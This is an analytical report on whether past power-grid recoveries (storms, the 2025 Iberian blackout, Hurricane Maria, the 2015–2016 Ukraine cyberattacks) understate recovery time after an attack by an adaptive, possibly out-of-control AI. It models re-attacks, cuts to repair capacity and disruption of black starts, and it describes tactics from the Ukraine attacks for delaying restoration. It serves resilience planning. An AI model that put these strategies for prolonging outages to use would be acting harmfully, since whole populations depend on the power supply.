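# Why past infrastructure recoveries may understate recovery time after an attack by an adaptive AI

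## What restoration times measure and why an adaptive attacker might lengthen them

Infrastructure recovery means restoring electricity, communications, transport and similar services after a disruption. Planners want to estimate how long it will take so they can decide how much fuel a hospital should store and how much food a city should hold. They usually base these estimates on how long past recoveries took. Utilities have restored power after many storms, floods and equipment failures, and they keep good records.

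Those records come mostly from events such as hurricanes, which damage a grid but do not respond to its repair. An adaptive attacker watches the defence and the repairs and changes its targets and methods in response, as people have done in wars and computer intrusions. An advanced AI system might do this faster and in more places at once, either on someone's orders or in a loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses "loss of control" to mean AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The restoration times that utilities recorded after storms may not apply to an attack by an adaptive AI.

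### Where the clock stops

A restoration time is the time from the loss of a service until a stated share of its users have it back. In *How long is a resilience event in a transmission system?*, Dobson and Ekisheva (2022) analysed 352 events on the North American high-voltage grid between 2015 and 2021, nearly all of them due to weather, in which at least ten lines, transformers or other elements failed close together. They measured from the return of the first element, typically about half an hour after the first failure. The median time was 4.3 hours to restore half of the elements, 39 hours for 90%, 65 hours for 95% and 69 hours for the last one, so the choice of share can change the figure for the same events sixteenfold. For hurricanes, the median was 109 hours to restore 95% of the elements and 257 hours to restore the last one.

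These figures are for the restoration of equipment, not of customers' power. High-voltage grids have alternative paths built in, so the return of the last line may not affect any customer's supply. That line may also be hard to reach, for example on a mountain in winter. On average, 41% of the total restoration time passed between the return of the second-to-last element and the return of the last, and Dobson and Ekisheva advise against using the last element's return as a measure.

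Restoration times also depend on which customers are counted. After Hurricane Sandy hit the north-eastern United States in 2012, utilities restored power to 99% of customers "who could receive power" within two weeks, according to Stockton's *Superstorm Sandy* (2016). That figure presumably excludes homes like those in *Identification and Classification of Restoration Interdependencies in the Wake of Hurricane Sandy*, by Sharkey, Nurre and colleagues, which describes flooded neighbourhoods where the power stayed off until someone had inspected each house's wiring or disconnected the house from the grid. Recovery times are much longer if they run until full repair, which a report from the US National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, put at several years for the power system after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita.

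Any comparison of recovery times after a storm and an attack must use the same endpoint for both, because an attacker who could delay only the last few repairs would multiply the time to full repair but hardly change the time to restore service to half of users.

### The claim and its four parts

The claim under test is that past recoveries understate how long recovery from an adaptive AI attacker would take, because such an attacker could strike many sectors at once, target repair logistics and spare stock, corrupt the software and parts that repairs depend on, and hit restored systems again. Paul Stockton, a former US assistant secretary of defense, came closest to stating this claim in his study of Hurricane Sandy, though he had hostile states in mind, not AI.

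Striking many sectors at once could slow restoration by limiting mutual aid, the lending of crews and equipment by utilities or countries that were not hit. Sandy cut off more than 8.5 million customers at its peak, and eighty utilities from across the country sent tens of thousands of workers to help. A utility on the West Coast could send its crews to New York because it knew Sandy would not hit it next. In a nationwide attack, Stockton argues, every utility chief and every governor would have a strong reason to keep their crews at home. Utilities also have time to prepare for a forecast storm, which an attacker would not usually give them. In the week before Katrina, Southern Company and its subsidiaries spent more than $7 million moving people and supplies into position, according to the National Academies' *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's Electricity System* (2017).

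Repair capacity is how much damage workers can repair in a week, given crews, parts, fuel, communications and safe access. Spare stock is the replacement equipment already available. It matters most for equipment that nobody can buy off the shelf, such as large power transformers, which are custom-built units that weigh up to hundreds of tons and change voltage on the high-voltage grid. An attacker could deliberately destroy spares that a storm would hit only by chance. Some of the delay would require no cleverness from the attacker. The 2017 National Academies report warns that police might treat attacked substations as crime scenes and infected computers as evidence, and keep repair crews away from both.

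Corrupted software is harder to spot than a fallen pole, because a compromised control computer may look normal. The safest remedy is a clean rebuild, which replaces the compromised system from copies known to be untouched instead of repairing it in place. Large transmission companies generally keep such copies carefully, but in 2017 some of the industry still did not. Stockton points out that hidden malware can reinfect replacement equipment even after a clean rebuild, and that attackers had already planted malicious code in update files on equipment makers' own websites. Mutual aid also helps less with corrupted software. Stringing a power line is much the same job everywhere, but each utility sets up its control systems differently, and an outsider who reconfigures one without knowing it well can easily put it out of action.

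A re-attack is a new strike on a system that crews have repaired or are still repairing. Stockton quotes a 2012 warning from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, that responders used to storms may assume there is only one wave and be unprepared for the next. The National Academies' *Recoverability as a First-Class Security Objective* (2018) records Richard Danzig of Johns Hopkins University telling a workshop that it is obvious when a hurricane is over but less obvious when a cyberattack is. Sandy had a mild natural equivalent of a re-attack when a second storm, nine days after landfall, cut off more than 150,000 additional customers and prolonged the recovery. But an attacker, unlike a storm, can choose targets by looking at what crews have just fixed, as Russia's repeated strikes on Ukraine's power system since 2022 have shown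 on a large scale.

### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

People improvise during recoveries. When Hurricane Irene hit Vermont in 2011, it washed away fifteen bridges that took years to rebuild, but Susan Landau of Tufts University told the same workshop that communities cut off for days or weeks managed admirably. After Sandy, a petrol station without electricity could reopen with a generator, and with the ports damaged, suppliers could truck fuel in from other states. Grid operators can use manual operation, in which staff run equipment by hand on site when they cannot use or trust its control computers. An attacker would find it harder to prepare for what a line crew improvises on the day than for a written recovery plan, which it can study in advance.

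Redundancy and variety also help. Stockton says the differences between utilities' control systems, which make it hard for utilities to lend each other experts, also make it hard to black out a whole country in a single attack. He leaves open how much the grid's spare paths would help against a sophisticated attack on many components, since the grid's complexity might instead make the effects worse.

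The 2017 National Academies report notes that intruders who break into a control system still need time to learn how it works before they can do damage with it, and defenders may find them during that time. Intruders are easier to detect on grid control networks than on office networks because the messages are regular and every reading has to agree with the physics of the current. That judgement was about human intruders, and a capable AI system would presumably learn faster. It would still need working computers, electricity, and network access that defenders can close.

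Finally, many attacks break very little. If a grid has lost power but its equipment is sound, operators can restore service outwards from neighbouring areas that still have power. If that isn't possible, they perform a black start, restarting the grid from generators that need no outside electricity. The National Academies' *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012) judged that restoration would in most cases be faster after a cyberattack than after a well-executed physical one. At the 2018 workshop, Danzig asked Tim Roxey, of the reliability corporation, how long a large grid would take to recover from a cyberattack, and Roxey said generally between a few hours and a few days. For purely digital attacks, this is a serious objection to the claim that past recoveries may understate recovery time. It isn't decisive, because Roxey added that it also matters whether the hackers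 can still cause damage, and the 2012 report acknowledges that malicious code set to activate later could cause recurring problems.

### A backlog model

A little arithmetic shows how these considerations bear on each other. Let *B* be the backlog of damaged sites, *r* the number of sites that crews repair each week and *a* the number that the attacker newly damages each week. The backlog shrinks by *r* − *a* sites a week, so clearing it takes

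*B* / (*r* − *a*) weeks.

If *a* is equal to *r* or greater, the crews never finish.

In an invented example, an event damages 120 sites and crews can repair 10 a week. With no further damage, repairs take 12 weeks. If the attacker re-damages 6 sites a week, net progress falls to 4 sites a week and repairs take 30 weeks. If the attacker also cuts repair capacity from 10 sites a week to 7, net progress falls to one site a week and repairs take 120 weeks.

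Users may not have to wait for every site to be repaired. Suppose the grid has enough spare paths that service returns once the crews are 72 sites ahead, with 48 still broken.

| | Repairs per week | New damage per week | Weeks to clear all 120 sites | Weeks until service returns (72 sites) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | 10 | 0 | 12 | 7.2 |
| Re-attack | 10 | 6 | 30 | 18 |
| Re-attack and reduced repair capacity | 7 | 6 | 120 | 72 |

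Redundancy shortens every restoration time by 40%, which saves many weeks, but the worst case still takes ten times as long as the storm case.

The worst case is so bad because it combines reduced repair capacity with re-attack. Cutting capacity from 10 repairs a week to 7 after an ordinary storm would lengthen recovery from 12 weeks to about 17. Under re-attack, the same cut lengthens it from 30 weeks to 120, because most of the crews' repairs were already only offsetting new damage. For the same reason, one extra repair a week, 8 instead of 7, shortens recovery from 120 weeks to 60. Recovery time also depends heavily on how long the attacker can keep going. If defenders shut the attacker out after ten weeks and get their full capacity back, they clear the remaining 110 sites in 11 weeks, and the whole recovery takes 21.

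A storm record gives *B*/*r* for a case where *a* was zero or close to it, so it is decent evidence about *r*, at least for the kind of damage storms do, but practically no evidence about *a*.

A threshold like the one in this toy model also appears in *Recovery of Interdependent Networks* (Di Muro, La Rocca and colleagues, 2016), which simulated networks that fail and recover at the same time. Above a critical probability of repair, the cascade of failures stopped and the system recovered completely. The simulations included no attacker, only failures spreading from one network to another.

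### How damage in one sector slows repair in another

The repair rate *r* is limited by whichever input supports the fewest repairs. If a utility has enough crews to repair 12 sites a week, parts for 10 and fuel for 15, it will repair 10. If flooding or sabotage then limits safe road access to 7 sites a week, it will repair 7, even if it hires more crews. An attacker may therefore be able to slow the grid's repair without attacking the grid again, by disrupting roads, fuel supplies or telephones.

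Sharkey and colleagues call such links restoration interdependencies, and collected 96 reports of them from newspaper coverage of Sandy. In half of these, work in one sector could not start until another sector had finished something. For example, the New York subway could not run its test trains until it had power, and telephone repairs had to wait for power poles. Nine reports concerned competition for the same scarce resource, commonly fuel or generators, as when ambulances and power crews needed the same fuel. Twenty involved a choice of ways around the problem, which is the improvisation described above. The counts are only a rough guide, because reporters only write about what they notice and several reports could concern one incident.

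*Recovery coupling in multilayer networks* (Danziger and Barabási, 2022) provides better evidence. It uses records of more than 5 million US power outages during 2019, collected from the live maps that utilities publish. Repairs usually rose in proportion to outages, but in large disruptions they fell well short of that proportion. To find out why, Danziger and Barabási looked at Tropical Storm Imelda, which flooded parts of the Houston area that September. After ten hours, 40% of outages within 5 km of a flooded road were still unrepaired, compared with under 5% of those more than 30 km away, which was about the same as without a storm. A general shortage of crews should have slowed repairs everywhere, so the flooded roads look like the cause, though worse initial damage in flooded districts may explain some of the gap.

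Their model makes the local repair rate equal to

*r*₀ × (1 − *α*(1 − *y*)),

where *r*₀ is the normal rate, *y* is the share of the supporting network nearby that still works, and *α*, between 0 and 1, is how strongly repairs depend on it. With *α* at 1 and half the roads open, repairs run at half speed. Unlike the *r* of the backlog model, this is a rate per broken site, so in normal conditions more breakages bring more repairs.

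When two networks each need the other for repairs, the pair has two stable conditions: one in which both mostly work, and one in which both have collapsed and neither can be repaired without the other. A small shock leaves them working, but a large enough one, especially one that hits both together, can push them into the collapsed condition, which Danziger and Barabási call a "catch 22". In their model, the networks stay collapsed even at high repair rates. The model omits one way out, which is that some utilities equip their trucks with generators and communications equipment that work when the grid and the telephone network are down. The model also suggests that a simultaneous attack on several sectors could cause a lasting collapse where separate attacks of the same total size would not.

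### What the model leaves out

The backlog model treats every site as equally hard to fix, but real restorations slow down sharply towards the end. At a steady pace, an event with half of its equipment back after 4.3 hours would reach 95% in about eight hours. The median time to 95% in Dobson and Ekisheva's data was 65 hours. The model therefore probably underestimates how long the last few per cent of any recovery takes, with or without an attacker.

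A larger omission is that *a* and *r* will change as both sides learn. Crews get faster with practice, managers move spares out of reach, and defenders close the route the attacker used. Meanwhile, the attacker finds out which repairs matter most and may concentrate on the 72 sites that would restore service. Formal models differ in how much of this they include. *A Dynamic Game Analysis and Design of Infrastructure Network Protection and Recovery* (2017) lets the attacker strike only once, and the defender then rebuilds without interference, which is close to the storm case. In *Cyber Recovery from Dynamic Load Altering Attacks* (Liu, Chu and Teng, 2023), repair crews travel between sites to remove malware from electrical equipment, while at every step the attacker does as much harm as it can with whatever it still controls. Each repair slightly reduces the attacker's ability to do harm,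 so *a* should fall as the work goes on. An attacker able to break back in or find new targets would not weaken in this way.

Running out of spares changes *r* abruptly. Suppose crews can repair 10 of the 120 sites a week while spares last, the warehouse holds enough for 40 sites, and factories then deliver enough for 2 sites a week. The first 40 sites take 4 weeks and the other 80 take 40, so the recovery lasts 44 weeks even without a re-attack. If the attacker had destroyed the warehouse beforehand, the recovery would last 60 weeks.

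## Recovery from an accidental blackout in Iberia and a hurricane in Puerto Rico

Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and damaged most of the island's power lines. The last customers waited nearly eleven months for electricity. The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal broke hardly any equipment, and by the next morning almost all of Spain had power again. Nobody attacked either grid, so restoration times can vary this widely even without an attacker.

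### Restarting Spain and Portugal

More than 50 million people lost electricity at 12:33 that day, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Voltage rose too high in southern Spain and generators there disconnected, which raised the voltage further and caused more generators to disconnect. Both national grids collapsed in under 90 seconds. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, attributes the collapse to several weaknesses in voltage control. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that Spain lost 25,638 MW of load and Portugal 5,900 MW, which was all the power the two countries were using.

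Protective devices disconnect generators and lines when voltage or frequency passes a set limit, before the equipment is damaged. The operators therefore had very little to repair. They still had a lot to do, because most power stations need electricity to start. A gas-fired plant has to run its pumps, fans and controls before it can generate anything. Some hydroelectric plants can start without outside power, because letting water into a turbine takes only as much electricity as a battery or small diesel generator can supply.

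A black start builds outwards from plants like these. Operators start one, energise a line to a nearby substation and connect a little demand. They then use the line to start a larger plant, and add more demand in blocks that match the new generation. If they add too much at once, the generators slow down and the small grid can collapse. This grid, which runs by itself, is called an "island". Once two islands are big and steady enough, operators synchronise and join them. A live line from a neighbouring country can replace the first hydroelectric plant.

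The Spanish government's official investigation, *Informe no confidencial Comite de analisis 28A*, gives the timings. At 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse, a substation in the Basque Country received power from France. Morocco began supplying the south with up to 100 MW at 13:04, and at 13:07 operators reconnected the first Spanish demand, 31 MW in the border town of Irun. Several hydroelectric plants were starting up meanwhile, and a line from France into Catalonia went live at 13:35. By 14:46 every nuclear plant had outside power for its own equipment. Thermal plants supply most of the steady power in a restart, but the first thermal unit connected only at 15:14.

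Operators joined the first two electrical islands at 17:49, and by 19:53 they had linked the north, the centre, the south and Catalonia. The number of thermal units running rose from 13 at 21:20 to 21 at 23:32. The investigators give both 22:30 and 23:30 as the time by which about half of demand was back. All of Madrid had power at 00:30. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, had energised every transmission substation by 04:00 and restored 99.95% of demand by 07:00, eighteen and a half hours after the collapse (Red Eléctrica, 2025).

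Restoring the first half of demand took ten or eleven hours, and restoring nearly all of the rest took about eight. Storm recoveries, by contrast, start fast and then become very slow. A restart gets easier over time because each plant that joins can help to start and steady the others, and no customer has to wait for a new pole. It finishes within a day because every step takes minutes or hours and none requires newly manufactured equipment.

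### What slowed the restart

Portugal had a harder time at first, because its only neighbour, Spain, was also dark. Its two plants with black-start capability failed on their early attempts and succeeded at 16:11 and 17:26, according to ENTSO-E (2025). Portugal waited more than three and a half hours for a first source of power, which Spain had received from France in eleven minutes. It still finished restoring its transmission grid before Spain did, at 00:22, perhaps because its system is much smaller. Its recovery isn't a clean example of a country restarting alone, because power sent from Spain from 18:36 sped up the rest of the work.

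In Spain, several plants that were required to be capable of a black start could not run stably, and joined only when power reached them from another section of the grid that was already energised. Some distribution companies could not control their substations remotely even after voltage returned, so they sent crews to operate them by hand, and control centres had trouble communicating with those crews. These failures were accidental, and an attacker who disabled remote control or telephones would worsen an existing weakness. Backup batteries at substations and telephone masts typically last only hours, so a long enough initial delay would drain them and cause further delays.

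The operators also began restarting the grid before anyone knew why it had collapsed. Investigators for the Spanish government later searched computer systems for signs of intrusion, going back as far as seven days before the blackout. If the operators had suspected an intruder at the time, they would have had to choose between restarting with computers they could not trust and checking the computers first while the batteries drained.

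### Eleven months in Puerto Rico

Hurricane Maria arrived two weeks after Hurricane Irma, and together they left Puerto Rico's whole grid inoperable. The U.S. Army's *Engineering solutions for the nation's toughest problems* reports initial estimates that the damage affected 80% of a system with 2,400 miles of transmission lines, 30,000 miles of distribution lines and 300 substations. Crews had to rebuild even the kind of high-voltage lines that often survive weaker hurricanes.

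The table combines an early estimate by the US Department of Energy (2017) with later counts from *2017 Hurricane Season* (2019), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The final date is from NPR's *Nearly a year after Maria, Puerto Rico officials claim power totally restored* (2018).

| Date | Days after landfall | Customers with power |
|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2017 | 29 | about 22% |
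| 3 January 2018 | 105 | 58% |
| 31 January 2018 | 133 | 71% |
| 28 February 2018 | 161 | 88% |
| 31 March 2018 | 192 | 95% |
| 30 April 2018 | 222 | 98% |
| 31 May 2018 | 253 | 99.3% |
| 14 August 2018 | 328 | 100% of those able to receive it safely |

The data have a gap between October and January because the island's utility, the Puerto Rico Electric Power Authority, could not estimate how many customers had power until January. The October figure is inferred from the island's electricity use and may be slightly low. In late March, when both measures were available, the U.S. Department of Energy (2018) reported that load was at 90.1% of its normal peak but 94.56% of customers had power.

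The utility had restored power to 90% of its customers by 7 March, day 168. Restoring the last tenth took another 160 days, almost as long as the first nine tenths. Crews spent more than two weeks making roads and hauling up poles to reach the final homes, in the hills above Ponce.

### Broken equipment, outside help and working logistics

The two cases differ most obviously in how much equipment broke. Even unlimited outside help could not have restored Puerto Rico's grid in a day, because crews first had to put up poles and wires. But damage alone doesn't explain why recovery took eleven months. According to Stockton, utilities took two weeks after Hurricane Sandy to reconnect 99% of the customers who could receive power. By the same measure, Puerto Rico took 243 days, about seventeen times as long, for less than a fifth as many customers. Much of that gap must come from Maria's heavier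 damage, but some comes from how late help arrived.

Mutual aid normally starts within days, or even before a storm makes landfall. Puerto Rico's utility did not formally ask mainland utilities for help until 31 October, about six weeks after Hurricane Maria. According to GAO, the industry sent two people on 3 November to assess the damage, management teams followed in December, and more crews, equipment and materials arrived in January. New York's utilities had organised a separate contingent through an agreement between governors.

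Ten days after landfall, the federal government filled part of the gap by putting the Army Corps of Engineers in charge of its repair effort. The Corps had never led a large power restoration in a domestic disaster. It had no contract ready for one, and a legal challenge from a rival bidder delayed its attempt to bring in more workers. When the effort peaked in February, about half of the line workers on the island were from the Corps or its contractors. The utility's count also rose fastest that month, by 17.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 over the previous four weeks. This is consistent with crews having been a bottleneck, although materials were also arriving.

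Materials were scarce because three hurricanes had hit the United States that season, and utilities in Texas and Florida were buying the same items. Some items were available only as fast as factories could make them. Puerto Rico had stockpiled few if any materials, and mainland utilities could not lend some of the equipment it needed because they did not use that type.

The ports and airports had no electricity at first. San Juan's port reopened after three days, but only in daylight, and every port and airport had limited capacity for about a week. These disruptions were too short to account directly for much of the eleven-month recovery. Slow contracts, scarce parts and difficult roads were problems for far longer.

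The same two hurricanes damaged more than 90% of the above-ground power lines in the US Virgin Islands, where the utility was also insolvent, but restoring power to all eligible customers took only about five months. The utility had just 55,000 customers and far fewer miles of line to rebuild than Puerto Rico's. It also had more money per customer. By July 2018, the federal government had committed about $14,500 per customer to restoring electricity there, compared with about $2,100 in Puerto Rico. Places that lose a similar share of their lines can therefore have very different restoration times, depending on how the total amount of work compares with repair capacity.

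Some of Puerto Rico's delay had local causes. The utility was about $9 billion in debt, had neglected maintenance and had cancelled its programme for cutting back vegetation near power lines. A solvent utility with its own stock of repair materials might recover from an attack faster than Puerto Rico's did from Hurricane Maria. An estimate that uses Maria as a baseline and adds time for an attacker should therefore first subtract the delay caused by the utility's bankruptcy.

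### Whether storms already cover failure in many sectors

One argument for relying on past recovery times is that they already include the effects of simultaneous failures. Maria knocked out power, ports, airports and roads together, and the restoration times in the table include all the resulting delays. In Spain, too, telecommunications problems slowed the return of power. A planner who multiplied Maria's eleven months by a factor for simultaneous failures would therefore count part of their effect twice.

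The argument holds for failures within the damaged area but is weaker for failures that spread to the places sending help. Puerto Rico's supporting sectors recovered well before its grid. A month after the storm, when about 22% of customers had power, 873 of the island's 1,110 petrol stations were open, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. They could open because fuel was still arriving from outside and nothing was damaging the stations again. The mainland could also still send crews, parts and money, though slowly. The closest the case comes to a strain on suppliers is the shortage of materials after three hurricanes, but those hurricanes left most of the country's utilities and factories untouched.

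The record therefore covers simultaneous failure in one region fairly well, but says little about an attack on the region and its suppliers together.

### Damage that stopped

In both cases the damage ended before most of the recovery began, and nobody attacked the people who came to help. France's grid was working normally within minutes, and crews in Puerto Rico did not have to worry that someone would cut down a new line because they had just built it. In terms of the backlog model, new damage was close to zero.

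Both recoveries had setbacks. In Iberia, the Moroccan connection tripped at 14:34, and operators had to restart the southern Spanish electrical island after an hour and a half of work. *Power restored to nearly all of Puerto Rico* (The Hill, 2018) reports that a major line failed in August 2018, during the final push, and cut off customers in San Juan and elsewhere. Crews coped with both setbacks, which is mild evidence that a recovery can absorb occasional new failures. Neither setback was a response to the repairs, so they provide little evidence about an attacker who keeps trying.

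Repeated interruptions could be especially costly during a black start, because an island that collapses loses the progress already made. Suppose an island needs *T* uninterrupted hours to become stable, interruptions arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* per hour, and operators start again from nothing after each one. The expected time to a stable island is then

(e^(*λT*) − 1) / *λ* hours.

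The first Spanish islands joined about five hours after French power arrived, so five hours is a reasonable value for *T*. With one interruption every ten hours on average, the expected time is 6.5 hours. It rises to 16 hours with one every two and a half hours, and to 147 hours, or about six days, with one every hour. These figures are pessimistic, since real operators build several islands at once, learn from each failure and may be able to draw power from a neighbouring grid. An attacker would also need to keep its access throughout. Even so, repeated interruptions could make a recovery that normally takes hours last for days without any equipment breaking.

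### Recoveries missing from the record

Restoration time can be measured only for service that came back. When Puerto Rico's utility announced that it had finished restoring power, some customers in the El Yunque rainforest still had none, according to The Week's *Officials in Puerto Rico say power has finally been restored*. The count also left out buildings that were unsafe to reconnect. In December 2018, the island municipalities of Vieques and Culebra were still relying on generators instead of the undersea line that used to supply them. Other customers had left. In the Virgin Islands, peak demand fell from 107 MW before the storms to 66 MW in May 2018, months after the utility had reconnected everyone eligible.

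Leaving out places that have not recovered makes recovery look faster. If seven of ten districts regain power, one at the end of each month for seven months, and three are still dark after a year, the average for the seven is four months. Counting the other three at twelve months each, the minimum they can have waited, raises the average to 6.4 months, and the true average is higher. The median for all ten is 5.5 months however long the last three take, so it is safer to plan with, provided the data include the unrecovered districts.

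Selection can also make recovery times look too long. Investigators write long reports about extreme events, and Maria contributed to the longest blackout in US history, so someone who read only case studies would overestimate how long recovery from an ordinary storm takes. That bias matters less to a planner who wants a worst case. The bigger problem for that planner is that both grids had working economies next door or across the water, so neither recovery can show how long the work would have taken without them.

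## The 2015 and 2016 cyberattacks on Ukraine's grid and later exercises in restarting a grid under attack

In December 2015, hackers blacked out parts of Ukraine by opening circuit breakers, the switches that connect lines and substations to the grid. About 225,000 customers of three distribution companies lost power. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation's threat-sharing centre (E-ISAC), calls these the first publicly acknowledged cyberattacks to cause outages.

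Unlike Hurricane Maria or the Iberian voltage collapse, the 2015 attack included steps meant only to slow repairs. The utilities still restored power within about six hours. The 2016 attack caused an outage of little more than an hour. Both recoveries fit Tim Roxey's estimate that a large grid would generally recover from a cyberattack in hours or days, so the reasons they were so quick matter.

### Six hours for power, months for control

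At about 3:30 p.m. on 23 December, operators at one company watched the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open breakers. The attackers hit all three companies within about half an hour. They had been inside the companies' networks for more than six months, and they cut the power using the companies' own control software. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) states that the attackers disconnected over 50 substations.

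E-ISAC concluded that the malware found in the networks had only given the attackers access or delayed the restoration, and had not caused the outage, as early reports had said. The attackers wiped workstations and servers, so operators lost their view of the grid. They ruined the devices that carry commands from the control centre to the substations, so operators could not have closed the breakers remotely even with new workstations. They scheduled backup power supplies to switch off, which disrupted telephones and data centres. They flooded one company's call centre with thousands of calls. E-ISAC later thought it more likely that the calls were meant to frustrate customers than to hide the extent of the outage from operators, as it had first appeared.

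Engineers went to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. The 2022 report says this took six hours. Idaho National Laboratory's training study *Baltavia Substation Power Outage* (2020) says it took less than four, and one of the companies reported that its substations were disconnected for three. None of these sources gives the share of customers restored by then, but it presumably took six hours to restore power to almost everyone.

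The control systems took far longer to restore. More than two months later, the companies still could not operate their breakers remotely and were running the substations by hand. Two months is 240 times six hours, so the choice of endpoint for recovery matters even more here than it did for storms. The companies presumably had to find, install and set up a replacement for each ruined communication device. E-ISAC later advised utilities to consider how many spares they need.

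Customers would hardly have noticed those two months, but the companies were more exposed during them because they had to send someone to the site for any new fault. E-ISAC rated the attack's effect on Ukraine's power system as low, since few of the country's customers lost power and none for long, but said the companies would probably rate it as high or critical.

### Why manual operation worked

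The 2015 attackers broke computers and communication devices but no transformers or lines, so workers could still reconnect substations on site. The high-voltage grid also stayed live. Salazar, Castro and colleagues point out in *A Tale of Two Industroyers* that after an attack on a distribution system, operators only have to reconnect the affected area to the rest of the grid. The engineers therefore did not need a black start.

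Manual operation also shut the attackers out, because nobody could open the breakers through the control systems once operators had taken them offline. The attackers had also ruined the communication devices that would have carried their further commands. In the backlog model, new damage *a* fell to about zero on the first evening.

A weakness of attacks through a control network is that the attacker must leave the communication devices working to hit restored substations again by the same route, so the operators can use them too. Destroying the devices delays the recovery once, but the attacker then can't attack again through them.

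An attacker could avoid this choice by leaving malware inside each substation that acts without outside instructions. According to Salazar and colleagues, the malware used in 2016 could in principle work that way. Crews would then have to disconnect the substation's own computers before closing the breakers, which would slow them down, but they could still do it by hand.

### The 2016 attack and the protective relays

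On 17 December 2016, attackers disconnected one high-voltage substation and cut power to about a fifth of Kyiv. The Baltavia study reports a lost load of 200 MW and an outage of an hour and a quarter, and again credits the quick recovery to a switch to manual operation. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2026) says about 225,000 customers lost power, but this looks like the 2015 figure, and the Baltavia study says fewer customers were affected in 2016.

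This time malware, which researchers call Industroyer or CrashOverride, sent the commands to the breakers automatically. One component wiped computers an hour or two after the breakers opened, and another deleted the files describing how a substation's devices work together. Salazar and colleagues write that without those files, operators could not recover a substation quickly or control its breakers remotely, and would have to reconnect it by hand.

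Another component was supposed to disable protective relays, the devices that disconnect equipment when a current becomes dangerous. Joe Slowik, a researcher at the security company Dragos, later argued that this component was the point of the whole attack. In his view, the attackers expected operators who had lost their view of the substation to hurry to reconnect it by hand, as they had in 2015. With the relays disabled, a surge of current as the power returned could damage the transmission equipment. In that case, according to the Dragos report quoted in SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage*, the outage "may have stretched to months or longer".

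If Slowik is right, the attackers had studied a successful recovery and tried to make the same response cause damage. Operators who reconnected before checking would have caused that damage themselves, so speed would have been a disadvantage.

The plan, if there was one, failed for two reasons. The component that targeted the relays contained programming errors and did not disable them. The attackers also reached fewer control systems than the hundreds they had tried to disrupt.

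The evidence for this reading is mixed. Two security companies analysed the malware and agree about what it could do. E-ISAC's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017) would have given that analysis 5 out of 5 for credibility, but gave the claim that the attackers used this malware in December 2016 only 3, "possibly true". The grid company had not confirmed finding the malware. Dragos said it had confirmed the malware's use, but kept some of its evidence private. One of the study's three authors worked for Dragos and left the scoring to the other two. The study notes that neither company had specified whether the substation had the type of relay the malware targeted, or whether the malware could reach those relays.

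Salazar and colleagues treat the malware as the cause of the blackout. They ran it in a simulated grid and against real substation devices, and found that one part of it sent rapidly alternating commands to a breaker, possibly to damage equipment. This supports the idea that the attackers wanted physical damage, though by a different mechanism from the one Slowik described. The researchers could not tell what the attackers had targeted, because the malware's configuration files are missing.

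The attackers may have included the relay component only to give the crews more work, not to cause damage, because someone has to go to the site to reset a relay disabled in this way. Slowik also acknowledged that other safeguards might have prevented damage even if the relays had failed. An attempt to cause damage seems plausible, but the claim that it could have lengthened the outage from an hour to months is much more speculative.

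The malware's launcher contained a second activation date, 20 December. The attackers may have planned to strike again three days after the first attack, or they may have included the date as a fallback in case the first attempt failed. E-ISAC's study mentions no second outage.

Dragos links the 2016 attack to Sandworm, the group it blames for the 2015 attack. Sandworm is widely believed to be part of Russian military intelligence. The group's later attacks also had mixed results. In April 2022, Ukrainian operators discovered a new version of the malware, with hard-coded targets in what appear to be three substations. It followed the control protocol more closely than the earlier version, but it is not known to have caused a blackout. In October 2022, during Russia's missile campaign, the group caused an outage by misusing the utility's own control software. According to Google Cloud's account,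 the attackers deployed a wiper two days later, but it hit only the utility's office network and not the control server. In at least two of these attacks, the steps that should have hindered recovery were less effective than they could have been.

### Whether crews could do it again

A highly automated substation can still be operated by hand. The chief executive of Ukraine's transmission company said the substation attacked in 2016 was one of the company's most automated, and crews still reconnected it in little over an hour. The greater risk is that a company with remote control employs fewer people who can go to a substation and run it by hand.

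The Baltavia study illustrates the problem with an imaginary utility that has cut its staff to save money. It has enough line workers to attend only a few substations at a time, and each visit takes at least three hours, including travel. These are invented figures for a training exercise, but the constraint is easy to put into numbers. If *n* substations need a visit, *c* crews are available and each visit takes *h* hours, the last substation is reconnected after about

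⌈*n*/*c*⌉ × *h* hours,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of rounds. The attackers of 2015 disconnected about 18 substations per company. The table supposes that a company has nine crews and that a visit takes three hours.

| Situation | Substations | Crews | Hours per visit | Hours until the last substation is back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly the scale of 2015 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
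| Five times as many substations | 90 | 9 | 3 | 30 |
| The same, with two hours of relay tests at each | 90 | 9 | 5 | 50 |
| The same, with a third of the crews unavailable | 90 | 6 | 5 | 75 |

The 2016 attack may slow later recoveries even though it failed, because a crew that takes Slowik's reading seriously will test the relays before closing a breaker, whether or not anyone has tampered with them.

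The worst case in the table is about three days, compared with eleven months in Puerto Rico. Recovery time also depends on the number of substations per crew, not the total number attacked. If an attack hit thirty companies and each lost 18 substations, each company's own crews could still finish in six hours. A wider attack would remove mutual aid, but the Ukrainian companies recovered without waiting long for help.

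The estimate assumes that crews know where to go. Operators who lose remote visibility have to check the state of each site by telephone, radio or a visit. Spanish control centres had trouble communicating with crews at substations in 2025, even without an attacker. False readings could be worse than none. *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021), from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, gives the example of a substation that appears to have power when it does not, so nobody thinks of restoring it.

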